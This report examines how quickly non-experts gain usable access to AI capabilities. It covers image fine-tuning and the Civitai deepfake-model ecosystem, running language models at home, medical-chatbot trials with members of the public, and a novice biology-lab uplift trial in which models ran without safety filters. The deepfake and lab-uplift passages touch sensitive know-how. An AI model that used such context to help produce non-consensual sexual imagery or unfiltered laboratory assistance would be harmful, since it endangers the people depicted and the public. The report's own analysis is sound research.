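DreamBooth changes the whole model, so each new subject requires another file of several gigabytes. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) leaves the model unchanged and trains a small add-on. If one layer of a model is a grid of 1,000 by 1,000 weights, LoRA freezes these million weights and trains two thin grids, of 1,000 by 8 and 8 by 1,000. The program multiplies the thin grids together to get a grid of the original size, then adds it to the frozen one. The thin grids contain 16,000 numbers, or 1.6% of the layer, so the add-on takes less memory to train and is easy to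 share.

Making an add-on remained harder than using one. By day 60, the browser interface offered a related technique that teaches the model a new word without altering its weights. It ran on graphics cards with 8 gigabytes of memory, but the user had to get through the installation first. On day 320, N00MKRAD's *SD GUI 1.11.0* (2023) brought LoRA training to a point-and-click Windows program. Other programs may have done so earlier, so 320 days is an upper limit.

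Most people did not need to train a model, because they could download one that someone else had trained. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) reports that Civitai, which became the main site for sharing these models, opened in November 2022. Softpedia's *What's new in DiffusionBee 2.5.1* records that Diffusion Bee accepted DreamBooth models from 11 November, 81 days after the release. Within a hundred days of the release, a Mac owner with no technical training could in principle use someone else's fine-tuned model.

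Later models sometimes brought back old obstacles. Black Forest Labs released Flux, a better open model, in August 2024. Tutorials promised a finished add-on in 15 minutes with 24 gigabytes of graphics memory. Very few laptops had that much, so Hawkins and colleagues are generous when they cite these tutorials to conclude that a consumer-grade laptop is enough. The memory requirement made no difference to people who only wanted to download an add-on.

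### Deepfakes

A deepfake is a realistic synthetic picture of an identifiable person. Most of those discussed here were made without consent. Hawkins and colleagues at the Oxford Internet Institute counted the models on Civitai that their makers had tagged "Celebrity" and found that the first appeared in November 2022, the month the site opened. Tools for making deepfakes were therefore public within 100 days of Stable Diffusion's release. Private use may well have started sooner, and the first uploader may have been a skilled programmer rather than a non-expert.

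The download figures are better evidence about non-experts. By the end of 2024 the site had 34,439 of these models, 80% of them LoRA add-ons, with 14.9 million downloads in total. Only 2,804 accounts had uploaded them, and a single account was responsible for 975. There were more than 5,000 downloads for every uploader, so a small group with some skill was supplying a much larger group that needed very little. However, downloads may overstate the number of users, since one person may download dozens of models, and nobody knows how many pictures each download produced. The count also leaves out models that people share in private groups.

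Many makers hinted in tags and descriptions that their models were for sexual images, though not every model in the count was. In a manual review of deepfake models on Civitai and Hugging Face, the researchers found 2,083, of which 96% depicted women. Not all the subjects were famous, and one had fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers.

Uploads of new models were still growing two years later. They jumped in August 2024, when Flux came out, and reached almost 2,400 in December. Simple tools had long existed by then, so this growth measures adoption more than ease of use, although better pictures probably attracted some of the new users.

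Children are among the victims. Hawkins and colleagues cite surveys in which 15% of American high school students had heard of a sexual deepfake of someone connected with their school, and 13% of British teenagers had experienced a sexually explicit one. Civitai signed up to safety principles from Thorn, a child-protection organisation, and reported blocking 400 attempts to upload models meant for child abuse material. Hawkins and colleagues found no models on the site designed for photorealistic pictures of minors. Sharing sites can evidently enforce such rules, but they cannot control files that people have already downloaded.

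### Image tools in chat services

In 2026 an ordinary user doesn't need any of these programs, because the large chat services can make pictures within a conversation. The service supplies the hardware, picks the model and can expand a vague request into a detailed prompt. Users can often attach a photograph instead of fine-tuning a model, as a hobbyist would have done in 2022. When the operator adds a better image model, customers can use it the same day, so there is almost no lag.

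This also applies to misuse. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (2026), which maps the technologies behind non-consensual intimate images, cites a news report about a letter according to which Apple threatened to remove Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, from its App Store over sexualised deepfakes. Apple has no similar control over open image models that people run on their own computers. According to Interconnects' *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering*, these models passed the "red line" of enabling deepfakes some time ago.

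### Why images were an easy case

Stable Diffusion was small enough to run on a gaming computer, so volunteers could test their improvements at home and everyone with such a computer was a potential user. By contrast, a language model on the scale of Anthropic's Claude Mythos would cost around $10,000 a day to run, according to a guess in Interconnects. Volunteer tools for text models have therefore mostly helped people run much smaller models.

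Pictures are also easy to check. A person who asks for a corgi on a beach can see at once whether they got one, without knowing anything about photography. A bad picture wastes only the seconds it took to make, so users can make several and discard the failures. If a model gets a difficult request right one time in five, a user who makes ten pictures has an 89% chance of at least one good one. The same success rate would be of little use to someone who couldn't recognise a good answer or had only one attempt.

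## Language models on personal computers

Setting up a language model on a home computer required programming skill and patience in 2023, but by 2026 it takes only a few minutes. Most of the remaining delay is due to limited memory. The strongest open-weight models need more memory than home computers have, so people who want to run a model themselves depend on smaller ones, which usually match the frontier models' benchmark scores six to twelve months later.

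### From LLaMA to simple installers

Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models, on 24 February 2023. It offered the weights only to researchers who applied, but somebody leaked them about a week later. On 10 March, 14 days after the announcement, the programmer Georgi Gerganov published llama.cpp, a program that could run the smaller LLaMA models on a laptop's ordinary processor. Users had to build the program themselves from its code.

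LLaMA continued whatever text the user typed instead of replying as a chatbot would, so a question might produce a list of further questions. On 13 March researchers at Stanford introduced Alpaca, one of the first versions tuned to follow instructions. They had fine-tuned the smallest LLaMA on 52,000 instructions and answers generated with an OpenAI model.

Ollama and LM Studio, which both use llama.cpp, followed later that year. *LM Studio vs Ollama* (Ganglani, 2026) calls them the two most popular tools for running models at home. LM Studio is a desktop program, while Ollama is mainly for people who use the command line, though it now has a desktop app too.

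Installation has since become quick. In TWiT's *How to Run AI Models Locally on Your Mac* (2026), beginners install Ollama and type one command, which downloads a 6.6-gigabyte model and starts a chat. Swanson's *Local model inference with Ollama* (2026) explains how a programmer can use another command to connect a local model to a coding agent such as Codex. In *As a relative AI novice, I set up free local AI*, Hunt (2026) reports finishing the whole setup on a Windows laptop in about five minutes. Hunt writes for a computing website, so this time is a fair guide for people who are comfortable with computers but new to AI, and a weaker one for people who rarely install software.

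### Fitting a model into memory

A language model produces text one token at a time, and for each token the computer has to read the weights the model uses. The weights therefore have to fit in memory that the processor can read quickly.

Developers have commonly stored each parameter as a 16-bit number, which takes two bytes. Quantization stores it in fewer bits. Four bits can represent only 16 values, compared with 65,536 for 16 bits, so a program quantizing a model to four bits rounds each parameter to one of 16 levels. To keep the rounding errors small, it divides the parameters into blocks and gives each block its own scale. The scales also take up some space, and Epoch AI uses an average of 0.54 bytes per parameter for a 4-bit model.

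For a model with 27 billion parameters, the weights take

- 27 billion × 2 bytes = 54 gigabytes at 16 bits
- 27 billion × 0.54 bytes ≈ 14.6 gigabytes at 4 bits.

Real files are close to this size. *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop*, a 2026 article on Hugging Face, lists Qwen3.6 27B at 15 gigabytes.

The computer also needs memory for a cache, which holds the model's working data about the conversation so far. Epoch allows 6.6 gibibytes for a conversation of 8,000 tokens and 2 gibibytes for other software. (A gibibyte is about 7% larger than a gigabyte.) The 27-billion-parameter model therefore needs 13.6 + 6.6 + 2.0 = 22.2 gibibytes in total, which just fits in the 22.4 gibibytes on Nvidia's RTX 4090, a gaming card.

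The same calculation for Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters, gives 5.6 terabytes at 16 bits and about 1.5 terabytes at 4 bits. The 4-bit weights alone would fill 48 of Nvidia's newer RTX 5090 cards, which have 32 gigabytes each. Even at one bit per parameter, K3 would take 350 gigabytes, nearly three times the memory of the largest MacBook Pro.

Many recent models are mixtures of experts, which use only some of their parameters for each token. This makes them faster but doesn't reduce the memory they need, because the next token may require different parameters. According to *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop*, an ordinary 70-billion-parameter model stored at 4 bits per parameter has to read about 40 gigabytes per token and generates 8 to 12 tokens a second on a recent MacBook Pro. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B has 117 billion parameters but uses only 5.1 billion for each token, and it generates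 40 to 60 tokens a second.

Quantization makes a model slightly worse. The same article estimates a loss of one to three points on the Artificial Analysis index at 4 bits, and a little more for DeepSeek V4 Flash. A volunteer fit that model's 284 billion parameters into 80.8 gigabytes by storing most of them in about two bits each. The published scores come from the full-precision model on a server, so a home user gets a weaker model than the one on the leaderboard.

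People whose graphics card has too little memory for a language model can use the computer's main memory instead. *Capacity over TFLOPS* (2026) tested a 27-billion-parameter model on a desktop computer with an ordinary six-core processor, 67 gigabytes of main memory and a graphics card with only 6 gigabytes of memory. Main memory is slower, so the user waits longer for each answer.

### Training small models on large ones

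Distillation trains a new, smaller model instead of compressing a large one. A developer collects the large model's answers to many questions, often including the intermediate reasoning, and trains the small model to produce the same text. Alpaca was an early example.

Training a small model on a larger model's outputs, called distillation, can improve it substantially. DeepSeek's R1 has 671 billion parameters, far too many for a home computer. In January 2025 DeepSeek trained a Qwen model with about 32 billion parameters on R1's outputs, and it scored 62% on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science questions, in Epoch AI's data. Qwen's own model of that size had scored 47% four months earlier. In May 2025 a distilled model with 8 billion parameters scored 61%, so the memory needed for roughly the same result had fallen by three-quarters in four months.

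A small model still stores fewer facts than a large one. Tunguz, an investor, argues in *birds dont fly like planes neither does ai* that small models make up for this by reasoning through problems that a large model can answer from memory. That works better for a logic puzzle than for an obscure drug interaction, which a model can't deduce if it never learned it.

### How far home computers trail the frontier

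In August 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the best models that could run on a single gaming graphics card matched the frontier after 6 to 12 months. Epoch first calculated the largest model that would fit on the card at 4 bits per parameter, which was about 28 billion parameters for the RTX 4090 and 40 billion for the RTX 5090. It then fitted one straight line to the scores of the best models under that limit and another to those of the best models of any size, and measured the average time between the lines.

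| Measure | Average lag in months |
|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis index | 6.3 |
| MMLU-Pro (general knowledge and reasoning) | 7.3 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 7.4 |
| LM Arena (users' votes between two answers) | 12.4 |

Epoch warned that developers are more likely to tune small open models to particular benchmarks, so the lag in real use may be somewhat longer than benchmarks suggest. The table is consistent with that warning, since the lag is longest on LM Arena, the only measure based on people's preferences. But LM Arena has its own biases, and small models were improving faster there than frontier models, by 125 points a year compared with 80.

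The 40-billion-parameter limit is also too high for long tasks. Epoch notes that reasoning models can average 20,000 tokens per answer, which increases the cache to 15 gibibytes. On an RTX 5090, that leaves room for a model of only about 25 billion parameters. The card also costs more than many whole computers. Epoch's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* (2025) describes models that run on a personal computer as accessible to billions of people, but the 6-to-12-month estimate applies only to the much smaller number who have a top gaming card.

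By the end of October 2026, Epoch AI had not listed a newer estimate for home hardware. Scattered results from that year suggest that the lag on public benchmarks was still less than about a year. Tunguz reports that Qwen3.8-27B scored 52 on the Artificial Analysis index, one point above GLM-5.2, a model about 28 times its size. According to yaroslavvb, the first closed model to reach GLM-5.2's score was GPT-5.4, in early March 2026. If both sources used the same version of the index, a model small enough for a gaming graphics card reached that score at most nine months after the first closed model did.

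Models that run on smaller computers may be further behind. In *qwen 9b matches frontier models* (2026), Tunguz says that Qwen3.5-9B, which runs in 12 gigabytes of memory, matched Claude Opus 4.1 on GPQA Diamond after three months. That lag is too short, because Tunguz dates Opus 4.1 to December 2025, but Anthropic released it in August. In Epoch's data, another closed model, OpenAI's o3-mini, had already scored slightly higher in January 2025, so the lag was about a year.

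*Blind Spots* (2026) tested models on tasks that an agent carries out by typing commands into a computer. All the models did worse on the harder of two task sets, but the small ones declined most. Qwen3.5-9B, for example, succeeded on 42.0% of attempts at the easier set and 21.6% at the harder one. *Beyond Scaling* (2026) argues that small models are already good enough for most of what a personal assistant does, such as scheduling and summarising, but concedes that they are well behind on open-ended science and vaguely specified programming. The usability lag may already be over for someone who wants help with a calendar.

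Experienced users report something similar. Sagrista Selles, in *Local agentic workflows are getting crazy good*, got little productive work from several generations of models on consumer hardware until Qwen3.6 arrived in April 2026. Pateder, in *Mythos-class models will diffuse throughout the world by 2029*, guesses that laptop models reach parity in real work 6 to 12 months after they reach it on benchmarks. Adding this to Epoch's estimate would give a full lag of one to two years. Few others have tried to estimate this part of the lag.

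In *The Desktop Frontier*, Osman (2026) predicted that a single RTX 5090 would run a model in GLM-5.2's class in roughly 18 months. By index score, that has already happened with Qwen3.8-27B. If Qwen3.8-27B turns out to be noticeably worse than GLM-5.2 at long programming jobs, though, the 18-month forecast could still be about right.

### Larger releases and rented computers

The five releases that Commey compared need very different amounts of memory, calculated here at 0.54 bytes per parameter.

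| Model | Days from announcement to weights | Parameters | Weights at 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, largest version | 264 | 1.5 billion | 0.8 GB |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 0 | 405 billion | 219 GB |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0 | 671 billion | 362 GB |
| gpt-oss-120B | 0 | 117 billion | 63 GB |
| Kimi K3 | 11 | 2.8 trillion | 1,512 GB |

Users waited longest for GPT-2's weights, but once OpenAI published them, an ordinary gaming computer could run the model. Hardly any individual can run Kimi K3, although its weights came much sooner. Commey suggests that release records also include the date when a particular kind of user can deploy each model. That date is harder to find than the others because it depends on the user's hardware, technical help and access to smaller versions.

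Growth in the largest models can therefore shorten the lag measured by release dates while people wait longer for a comparable model that runs on a home computer. K3 has almost seven times as many parameters as Llama 3.1 405B, which came out two years earlier. Over roughly the same period, the maximum memory of a MacBook Pro stayed at 128 gigabytes. Improvements in small models have so far made up for much of this difference. The best score among models that run on that laptop rose from 10 to 47 between May 2024 and May 2026, according to *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop*.

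Hosting firms remove the memory problem by spreading the cost of the hardware over many customers. Any firm with enough accelerators can offer an open-weight model, so firms have to compete on price. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) found that the price of reaching a given benchmark score had fallen five- to tenfold a year for the most cost-effective models, open and closed. It attributes about a threefold annual fall to better algorithms and the rest to cheaper hardware and competition.

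Sagrista Selles paid $0.14 per million tokens sent to DeepSeek V4 Flash and $0.28 per million received. At those prices, someone who sends a million tokens a month and receives 200,000 pays about 20 cents. Running the same model at home requires a laptop with the maximum memory, and even that laptop can only run a heavily compressed version. Sagrista Selles suspects that the hosted price is subsidised, but even if it rose many times over, a light user would still pay less than the cost of the laptop. However, customers have to trust the host with their data and need an internet connection.

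### What users of r/LocalLLaMA struggled with

The best evidence about the obstacles people face after downloading a model comes from r/LocalLLaMA, a large Reddit forum for people who run open models. *Open AI in the Wild* (Lee, Howison and colleagues, 2026) collected 52,518 posts and 731,615 comments from the forum, dated March 2023 to January 2025. A program sorted the posts into 56 topics, and the researchers chose 23 that were relevant to their questions. They then selected heavily discussed threads from these topics and from a group of unsorted posts, and one researcher read the threads and coded them by theme. The paper gives the size of this final sample as 134 posts in one place and 124 in another.

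Many members described a steep learning curve, with complicated installation steps and instructions scattered across code repositories. One pointed out that a private copy of the Firefox browser is easy to run and asked why a language model should be harder. That member had tried Ollama, found that it had no Windows version at the time and had to be started from a terminal, and called it "a usability nightmare". Others complained that open models knew too little of their language or were worse than closed ones.

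Cost discouraged some people from running models on their own computers and attracted others. One member calculated that an Apple laptop would have to run a small model at full capacity for six years before it became cheaper than using OpenAI's service. Another had processed 8 billion tokens at home for $20 of electricity, when the cheapest hosted service would have charged $400. The savings depend largely on whether people already own the computer and have enough work to keep it busy.

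Members often solved these problems together. When someone posted WizardVicunaLM, a promising fine-tuned model, but couldn't afford to train larger versions, others donated computing time and shared the results in several quantized formats. Members also pooled tests of 8-, 6-, 5- and 4-bit models, because people often uploaded quantized files without checking how much quantization had reduced their quality.

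Software updates also caused trouble, as new versions of llama.cpp sometimes stopped working with older model files. Many users supported GGUF, a new standard format, to prevent this. One experienced member made KoboldCpp, a separate version of the program that put more emphasis on stability. A llama.cpp developer complained on the forum that too much effort went into training models and too little into the software around them. Lee and colleagues recommend that developers make new models work with the common tools on release day and publish scores for the quantized versions, which would save volunteers from repeating the same repairs.

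The study probably understates the difficulties of non-experts. People who gave up early, or never tried, are unlikely to have joined the forum. To reduce noise, the researchers also excluded threads about operating-system problems and specific consumer hardware, where beginners' installation problems would be most likely to appear. The sample ends in January 2025, before many of the simpler installers' current features existed, so it is better evidence of the kinds of obstacles than of how common they are now.

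### Written instructions and AI assistants

Instructions help people choose a model that fits their computer, install it and work out what went wrong. The advice on choosing goes out of date quickly. Classmethod's *local llm guide 2026 summer* (2026) lists its recommendations from January and July side by side. None of the January recommendations for general chat, coding, low cost or images remained in July, and only gpt-oss-20b remained in the category for light computers.

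Software now automates some steps that users once did by following instructions. The forum study's sample includes a thread telling users to get Llama 2's prompt format right, which meant putting special markers around each message. Installers now usually add these markers automatically. Instructions for steps that a program can do for everyone are likely to disappear, while advice about which model suits a particular job will probably last longer.

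An AI assistant can meet much of that remaining need. It can read an error message, ask how much memory the computer has and suggest the next command, and an agent with access to the computer can run the command itself. The assistant needs to search the web for current models, since the recommendations in its training data may be out of date. AI also increasingly writes the guides. TWiT, for example, labels its beginner's guide as AI-generated and human-reviewed.

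Nobody seems to have tested how much an AI assistant's help with installation shortens the lag before non-experts can use a model on their own computers. A useful trial would give people with no technical background the same laptop and task, have some follow a written guide and others ask an assistant, and record how many got a correct result and how long they took. The assistant would probably help most when something unexpected went wrong, because a guide's author can't anticipate every computer. But most people who can ask a good hosted assistant for help already have access to a stronger model than the one they are installing, so this help mainly benefits those who need privacy, offline use or freedom from a provider's restrictions.

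## Medical advice for the general public

Anyone with a phone can ask a chatbot about their symptoms, so hardware and installation cause no delay here. The remaining usability lag is in the last step, where an untrained person has to get the right result from a working tool. This step has proved difficult in medicine. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2025) noted in the April 2025 preprint of a randomised trial that AI models already had nearly perfect scores on medical licensing exams. Yet members of the public who consulted chatbots in that trial did no better than people who looked things up for themselves.

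### A trial with 1,298 people

*Nature Medicine* published the trial in February 2026 as *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios about common conditions, from a cold to bleeding around the brain, and revised each one until they agreed which of five levels of care was right: self-care, a routine appointment, an urgent appointment, a hospital emergency department or an ambulance. Four other doctors, who had not seen those answers, listed the conditions that could explain each case. The scenarios also included irrelevant details, so participants had to work out what mattered.

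The researchers randomly assigned 1,298 UK adults to four groups. One group used GPT-4o, one used Llama 3, and one used Command R+, which searches the web before it answers. The control group could use whatever they normally would at home, which for most people meant a search engine or a trusted site such as the National Health Service's. Participants chose a level of care for one or two scenarios and named the conditions behind their choice. Each group gave 600 answers.

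When given the full scenarios directly, the models named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right level of care in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right level of care in fewer than 44.2%.

The control group had 1.76 times the chatbot users' odds of naming a condition correctly. If a third of the chatbot users succeeded, that ratio would put the control group at about 47%. The groups did not differ significantly in choosing the right level of care. Participants overall chose correctly 43% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing, and every group tended to underestimate how urgent the problem was.

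The models could nearly always name a condition on the doctors' list, but they often disagreed with the doctors about the level of care. Since they had not reached parity with experts on level of care, the usability lag for that task had, strictly speaking, not yet begun. Naming conditions is the clearer case of a lag.

### How users lost the right answer

Bean and colleagues also checked whether each model had mentioned a relevant condition at any point in its conversations with users.

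| Model | Named a relevant condition alone | Named one in conversation | Chose the right level of care alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% | 48.8% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% | 55.5% |

The average success rate in identifying a relevant condition fell from 95% to 69% when a person described the case to the model, and to below 35% in the person's own written answers. The first drop was about 26 percentage points and the second at least 34, so more of the loss came after the model had mentioned a relevant condition.

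Missing information explains much of the first drop. The researchers read 30 conversations, and in 16 of them the user's first message gave only part of the relevant information. Seven of those 16 users added symptoms later, sometimes in response to the model's questions. The Star's *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (2026), a reprinted New York Times article, describes a participant whose scenario was about gallstones. The participant reported severe stomach pains lasting an hour but left out where the pain was and how often it came, and the model suggested indigestion.

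The models made mistakes too. Two users described the same brain bleed to GPT-4o, both mentioning a terrible headache, a stiff neck and trouble with light. GPT-4o advised the first to rest in a dark room and the second to go to an emergency department. Only the second user said that the headache had started suddenly, which is an important warning sign of a bleed, though Bean and colleagues treat the two replies as inconsistent answers to very similar messages. A doctor would have asked the first user how the headache started. Even without that detail, the advice to rest was poor, because a stiff neck and sensitivity to light can be signs of meningitis.

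One model recommended an incomplete American phone number and Australia's emergency number in the same conversation. Another focused on the words "Saudi Arabia", which were not central to the case. Users could also get poor answers by asking narrow questions, such as whether stress might be the cause.

The second drop came from users having to choose among the models' suggestions. The models mentioned an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct. Users listed an average of 1.33 conditions in their final answers, of which 38.7% were correct, only slightly better than picking from the models' suggestions at random. The scoring added to the drop because an answer counted as correct if any condition in it was right, so users who listed fewer conditions had fewer chances to be correct.

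Patients can't check a diagnosis just by looking at it, as they could a generated picture. *Faithful or Just Plausible* (2026) offers some small-scale support for this explanation. Ten laypeople and five doctors rated chatbots' answers to patients' questions. The doctors saw clear differences between the models, while the laypeople rated all of them favourably.

### Exams and simulated patients

Bean and colleagues also tested the models on 236 MedQA questions about the same conditions as the scenarios, to find out whether an ordinary benchmark would have predicted these results. MedQA consists of multiple-choice questions from medical licensing exams. The models usually beat the approximate pass mark of 60%. Their exam scores were higher than their users' scores for naming conditions in all 30 combinations of model and scenario. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the exam questions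 while its users scored below 20%. The two sets of scores were also largely uncorrelated, so a good exam result on one condition did not mean that users would do well with it.

An exam question skips both steps at which users lost the right answer. The question already states the important symptoms, and nobody has to interpret the model's reply. Exam questions also provide answer options, and *MedRoundsQA* (2026) found that the models it tested got most of their accuracy from exploiting these options rather than from open-ended reasoning.

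Bean and colleagues found that simulated patients did much better than human users, even though such tests seem more realistic because the model being tested has to hold a conversation. GPT-4o played the patient in 300 conversations, with instructions to use everyday language, add no symptoms and behave as if it had no medical knowledge. It named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time and chose the right level of care 57.3% of the time.

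The simulation was also a poor guide to which scenarios people would find hard. When simulated patients scored ten points higher on a scenario, people scored only two to three points higher on level of care, with wide margins of error. For naming conditions, there was no relationship between the two sets of scores.

One reason may be that telling GPT-4o to act as if it has no medical knowledge doesn't remove that knowledge. When given the whole scenario, it named a relevant condition nearly 95% of the time, so it was probably better than most people at choosing which symptoms to mention and which suggestion to accept. The simulated patients also varied much less than real people did. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, all ten chose the right level of care or all ten chose the wrong one.

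*MedRoundsQA* tries to add some of this variety by giving simulated patients different personas. A model diagnosed the same illness correctly when the patient was informative but incorrectly when the patient was vague. On 60 difficult cases, junior hospital doctors using the same chat interface got 48% right and the models got 27%. *MedRoundsQA* recommends tests with simulated patients as a cheap stage before studies with people. Such tests can help developers find models that ask poor questions, but Bean and colleagues' results give little reason to trust a model because it passes them.

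### Would newer models do better?

The trial ran from August to October 2024, about 16 months before *Nature Medicine* published the results. An OpenAI spokesperson told the New York Times that the company had since phased out the model used in the study and that its current models were much better at health questions. According to the company's data, the current models were about six times more likely to ask a follow-up question.

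Rebecca Payne, a family doctor who helped lead the trial, said in the University of Oxford's announcement that AI "just isn't ready to take on the role of the physician". The trial supports that statement for the three models it tested, all from 2024. Applying it to the chatbots people were using in 2026 requires assuming that newer models fail with users in the same way. The age of the tested models is a serious objection, because on one difficult medical benchmark OpenAI's GPT-5 beat GPT-4o by 29% on reasoning and licensed experts by 24%, according to *Making Chatbots more human*.

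However, the 2024 models already named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time when they had the whole scenario, so the models' medical knowledge was not what held users back. A more knowledgeable model could add at most about five percentage points. Better follow-up questions, clearer answers and better judgement about urgency would help more.

The evidence on those abilities is mixed. *ThReadMed-QA* (2026) tested models on 238 real consultations in which patients asked several questions in a row. GPT-5 gave fully correct answers 41.2% of the time, compared with 18.6% for GPT-4o. Both were plainly wrong in 11 to 12% of cases, so GPT-5's advantage was that more of its answers were fully rather than partly correct. All the models also wrote replies around four to six times as long as the doctors', which gives patients more to sort through.

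Models also remain weaker at the start of a case, which is where somebody at home usually is. Fierce Healthcare's *Gen AI chatbots continually struggle with differential diagnoses* describes a test of 21 models, including GPT-5, on 29 standard cases. The models reached the correct final diagnosis more than 90% of the time but did poorly at producing a differential diagnosis, the list of conditions that could explain the symptoms so far. The researchers supplied information in stages, and TechTarget reports that accuracy improved once the models had laboratory results and scans, which a person deciding whether to see a doctor does not have.

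Models are less accurate at choosing a level of care, so users have less expertise to miss out on. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) found that five recent models chose correctly in 63.6% of cases with exam-style questions and 70.1% with messages written the way patients write. These figures can't be compared directly with the 56.3% in Bean and colleagues' trial, which used different cases. An earlier review, *Accuracy of online symptom assessment applications, large language models, and laypeople*, reported average accuracy of 57.8% to 70.0% for models and 47.3% to 62.4% for unaided laypeople. At those averages, even perfect communication between users and models would improve people's decisions by only about ten points.

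Nobody appears to have repeated the trial with newer models, so we don't know whether the lag for general-purpose chatbots has ended. Newer chatbots have probably reduced the first drop by asking more questions. There is less reason to think users have become better at choosing among the answers.

### Systems designed for patients

In trials, purpose-built systems have improved parts of this process. None of these trials has yet followed untrained people using a recent model from their first message to a correct decision about their own care.

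The best evidence that software can improve people's medical decisions comes from symptom checkers, an older kind of tool. In *Technology-supported self-triage decision making*, Kopka, Wang and colleagues (2025) asked 600 people in Germany to choose between self-care, a doctor and emergency care for cases that real patients had written up. Participants then saw advice from either ChatGPT or Ada, a symptom checker, and could change their answers. Accuracy rose from 53.2% to 64.5% with Ada but barely changed with ChatGPT (54.8% before, 54.2% after).

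Ada's advantage came from cases that people could safely treat at home. Participants recognised 13.1% of these before seeing Ada's advice and 36.9% afterwards. With ChatGPT, the share fell from 16.3% to 8.1%, as its advice tended to make people more cautious. In separate interviews, some people found it helpful that Ada estimated how many people in 100 with these symptoms have a given condition. One ChatGPT user was confused because it had listed the worst possibilities first. In the trial, the researchers had entered the symptoms and participants only had to interpret the advice, so ChatGPT's failure to help wasn't due to how well participants described the case. However, the trial took place in March 2024, so the objection about old models applies to it even more strongly.

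Google's researchers have focused on getting better information from patients. In small studies with 163 people, Sayres, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Better Health Conversations*, found that participants preferred a chatbot that asked about their situation, even if they had to wait several turns for an answer. Breda, Yousif and colleagues (2026), in *SymptomAI*, then tested this approach with 13,917 Fitbit app users, who described their own symptoms. One version of the chatbot let the user lead the conversation, while the other four interviewed the user before giving a final list of possible conditions. The interviewing versions were on average 27.57% more accurate, where a list counted as accurate if its top five conditions included the diagnosis that the user reported receiving from a health professional.

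The model's lists were also more accurate than those of doctors who read the same conversations. This isn't a full comparison with a medical appointment, because the doctors couldn't ask their own questions. More importantly for the usability lag, the study measured the model's conclusions but not what its users did. Breda and colleagues say that incomplete or misrepresented information from users largely explains the poor results in Bean and colleagues' trial. But the larger drop in that trial came after a model had named a relevant condition, which suggests otherwise. An interview can do little to reduce that drop unless it also leads to a shorter or clearer answer.

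Another way to deal with the second drop is to give the chatbot's output to a doctor. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* (Tao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested PreA, a system that interviews patients in China before they see a specialist and writes a report for the specialist. In the trial of 2,069 patients, consultations averaged 3.14 minutes with PreA and 4.41 minutes without it, according to the review *Generative AI for Establishing the Chief Complaint*. Patients also found it easier to communicate with the specialist. They spent about three and a half minutes with the chatbot, so PreA saved time for doctors but not for patients.

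In the United States, *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (Tan, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) compared a plain chatbot with one that used the same model but guided people through preparing for an appointment. Among the 802 participants, 73.8% felt prepared after using the guided version, compared with 57.0% after the plain one. Doctors also rated the guided conversations as more complete. But doctors' ratings did not correlate significantly with patients' ratings of the same conversations, so a patient who feels well prepared has not necessarily received better help.

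Medical training may make the model's suggestions easier to use. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, 68 students diagnosed cases with or without a language model. Those with the model put the correct diagnosis first 77.5% of the time, and the others 32.4%. These students knew enough to recognise a plausible answer but not always to find it unaided. But greater expertise doesn't guarantee a larger benefit. Bean and colleagues cite a study in which doctors with a language model did only slightly better than doctors without one, and both groups did worse than the model alone.

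### Delays in clinics

Hospitals and surgeries face a separate delay. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that medical AI systems often take another three to five years to come into wide use after they match human accuracy in research. Regulators must approve them, clinics must fit them into their routines, and doctors must learn to use them. By comparison, software developers widely adopted AI coding assistants within one to four years of their release.

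Those three to five years mostly measure adoption by institutions, so they can't simply be added to the usability lag for patients, who can use a general-purpose chatbot without waiting for a hospital to approve it. Tan and colleagues cite a poll that found one in four American adults had used AI for health advice. Many people are therefore using these models before anyone has tested whether the public can use them well, and their doctors have to deal with the results during appointments.

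Regulators could also make the delay in clinics useful by spending part of it on trials with ordinary users, as Bean and colleagues recommend. Approval based on exam scores would take time without revealing the problems they found in their trial. Such a trial need not take years, since they collected all their data in under eight weeks.

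## Novices in the biology laboratory

In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 outscored 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to an essay for METR by an organiser of a later laboratory trial. That result marks the start of the usability lag for people with no laboratory experience who want a model's help with real experiments. In the trial that summer, novices with AI models completed a sequence of laboratory tasks no more often than novices with only the internet. Nobody appears to have published a comparable trial since, so we don't know whether the lag has ended.

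A randomised uplift trial assigns participants at random to work with or without an AI model, so the two groups are likely to start with similar ability. Most published trials in biology have tested people on written plans or questions. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "real uplift" for an improvement in what an unskilled person can do at the bench. Real uplift is harder to measure because the trials need equipment, safety staff and a lot of the participants' time.

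### The Active Site trial

The research nonprofit Active Site ran its trial in Cambridge, Massachusetts, from 26 June to 22 August 2025. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports that 153 people took part. Most were undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. Because half came from biological fields, many were familiar with the subject but new to the laboratory.

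Of the 153 participants, 77 could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI as well as the internet, while the other 76 had only the internet. The models ran without the safety filters that normally screen biology questions. All participants had four hours of training in using AI models before the random assignment.

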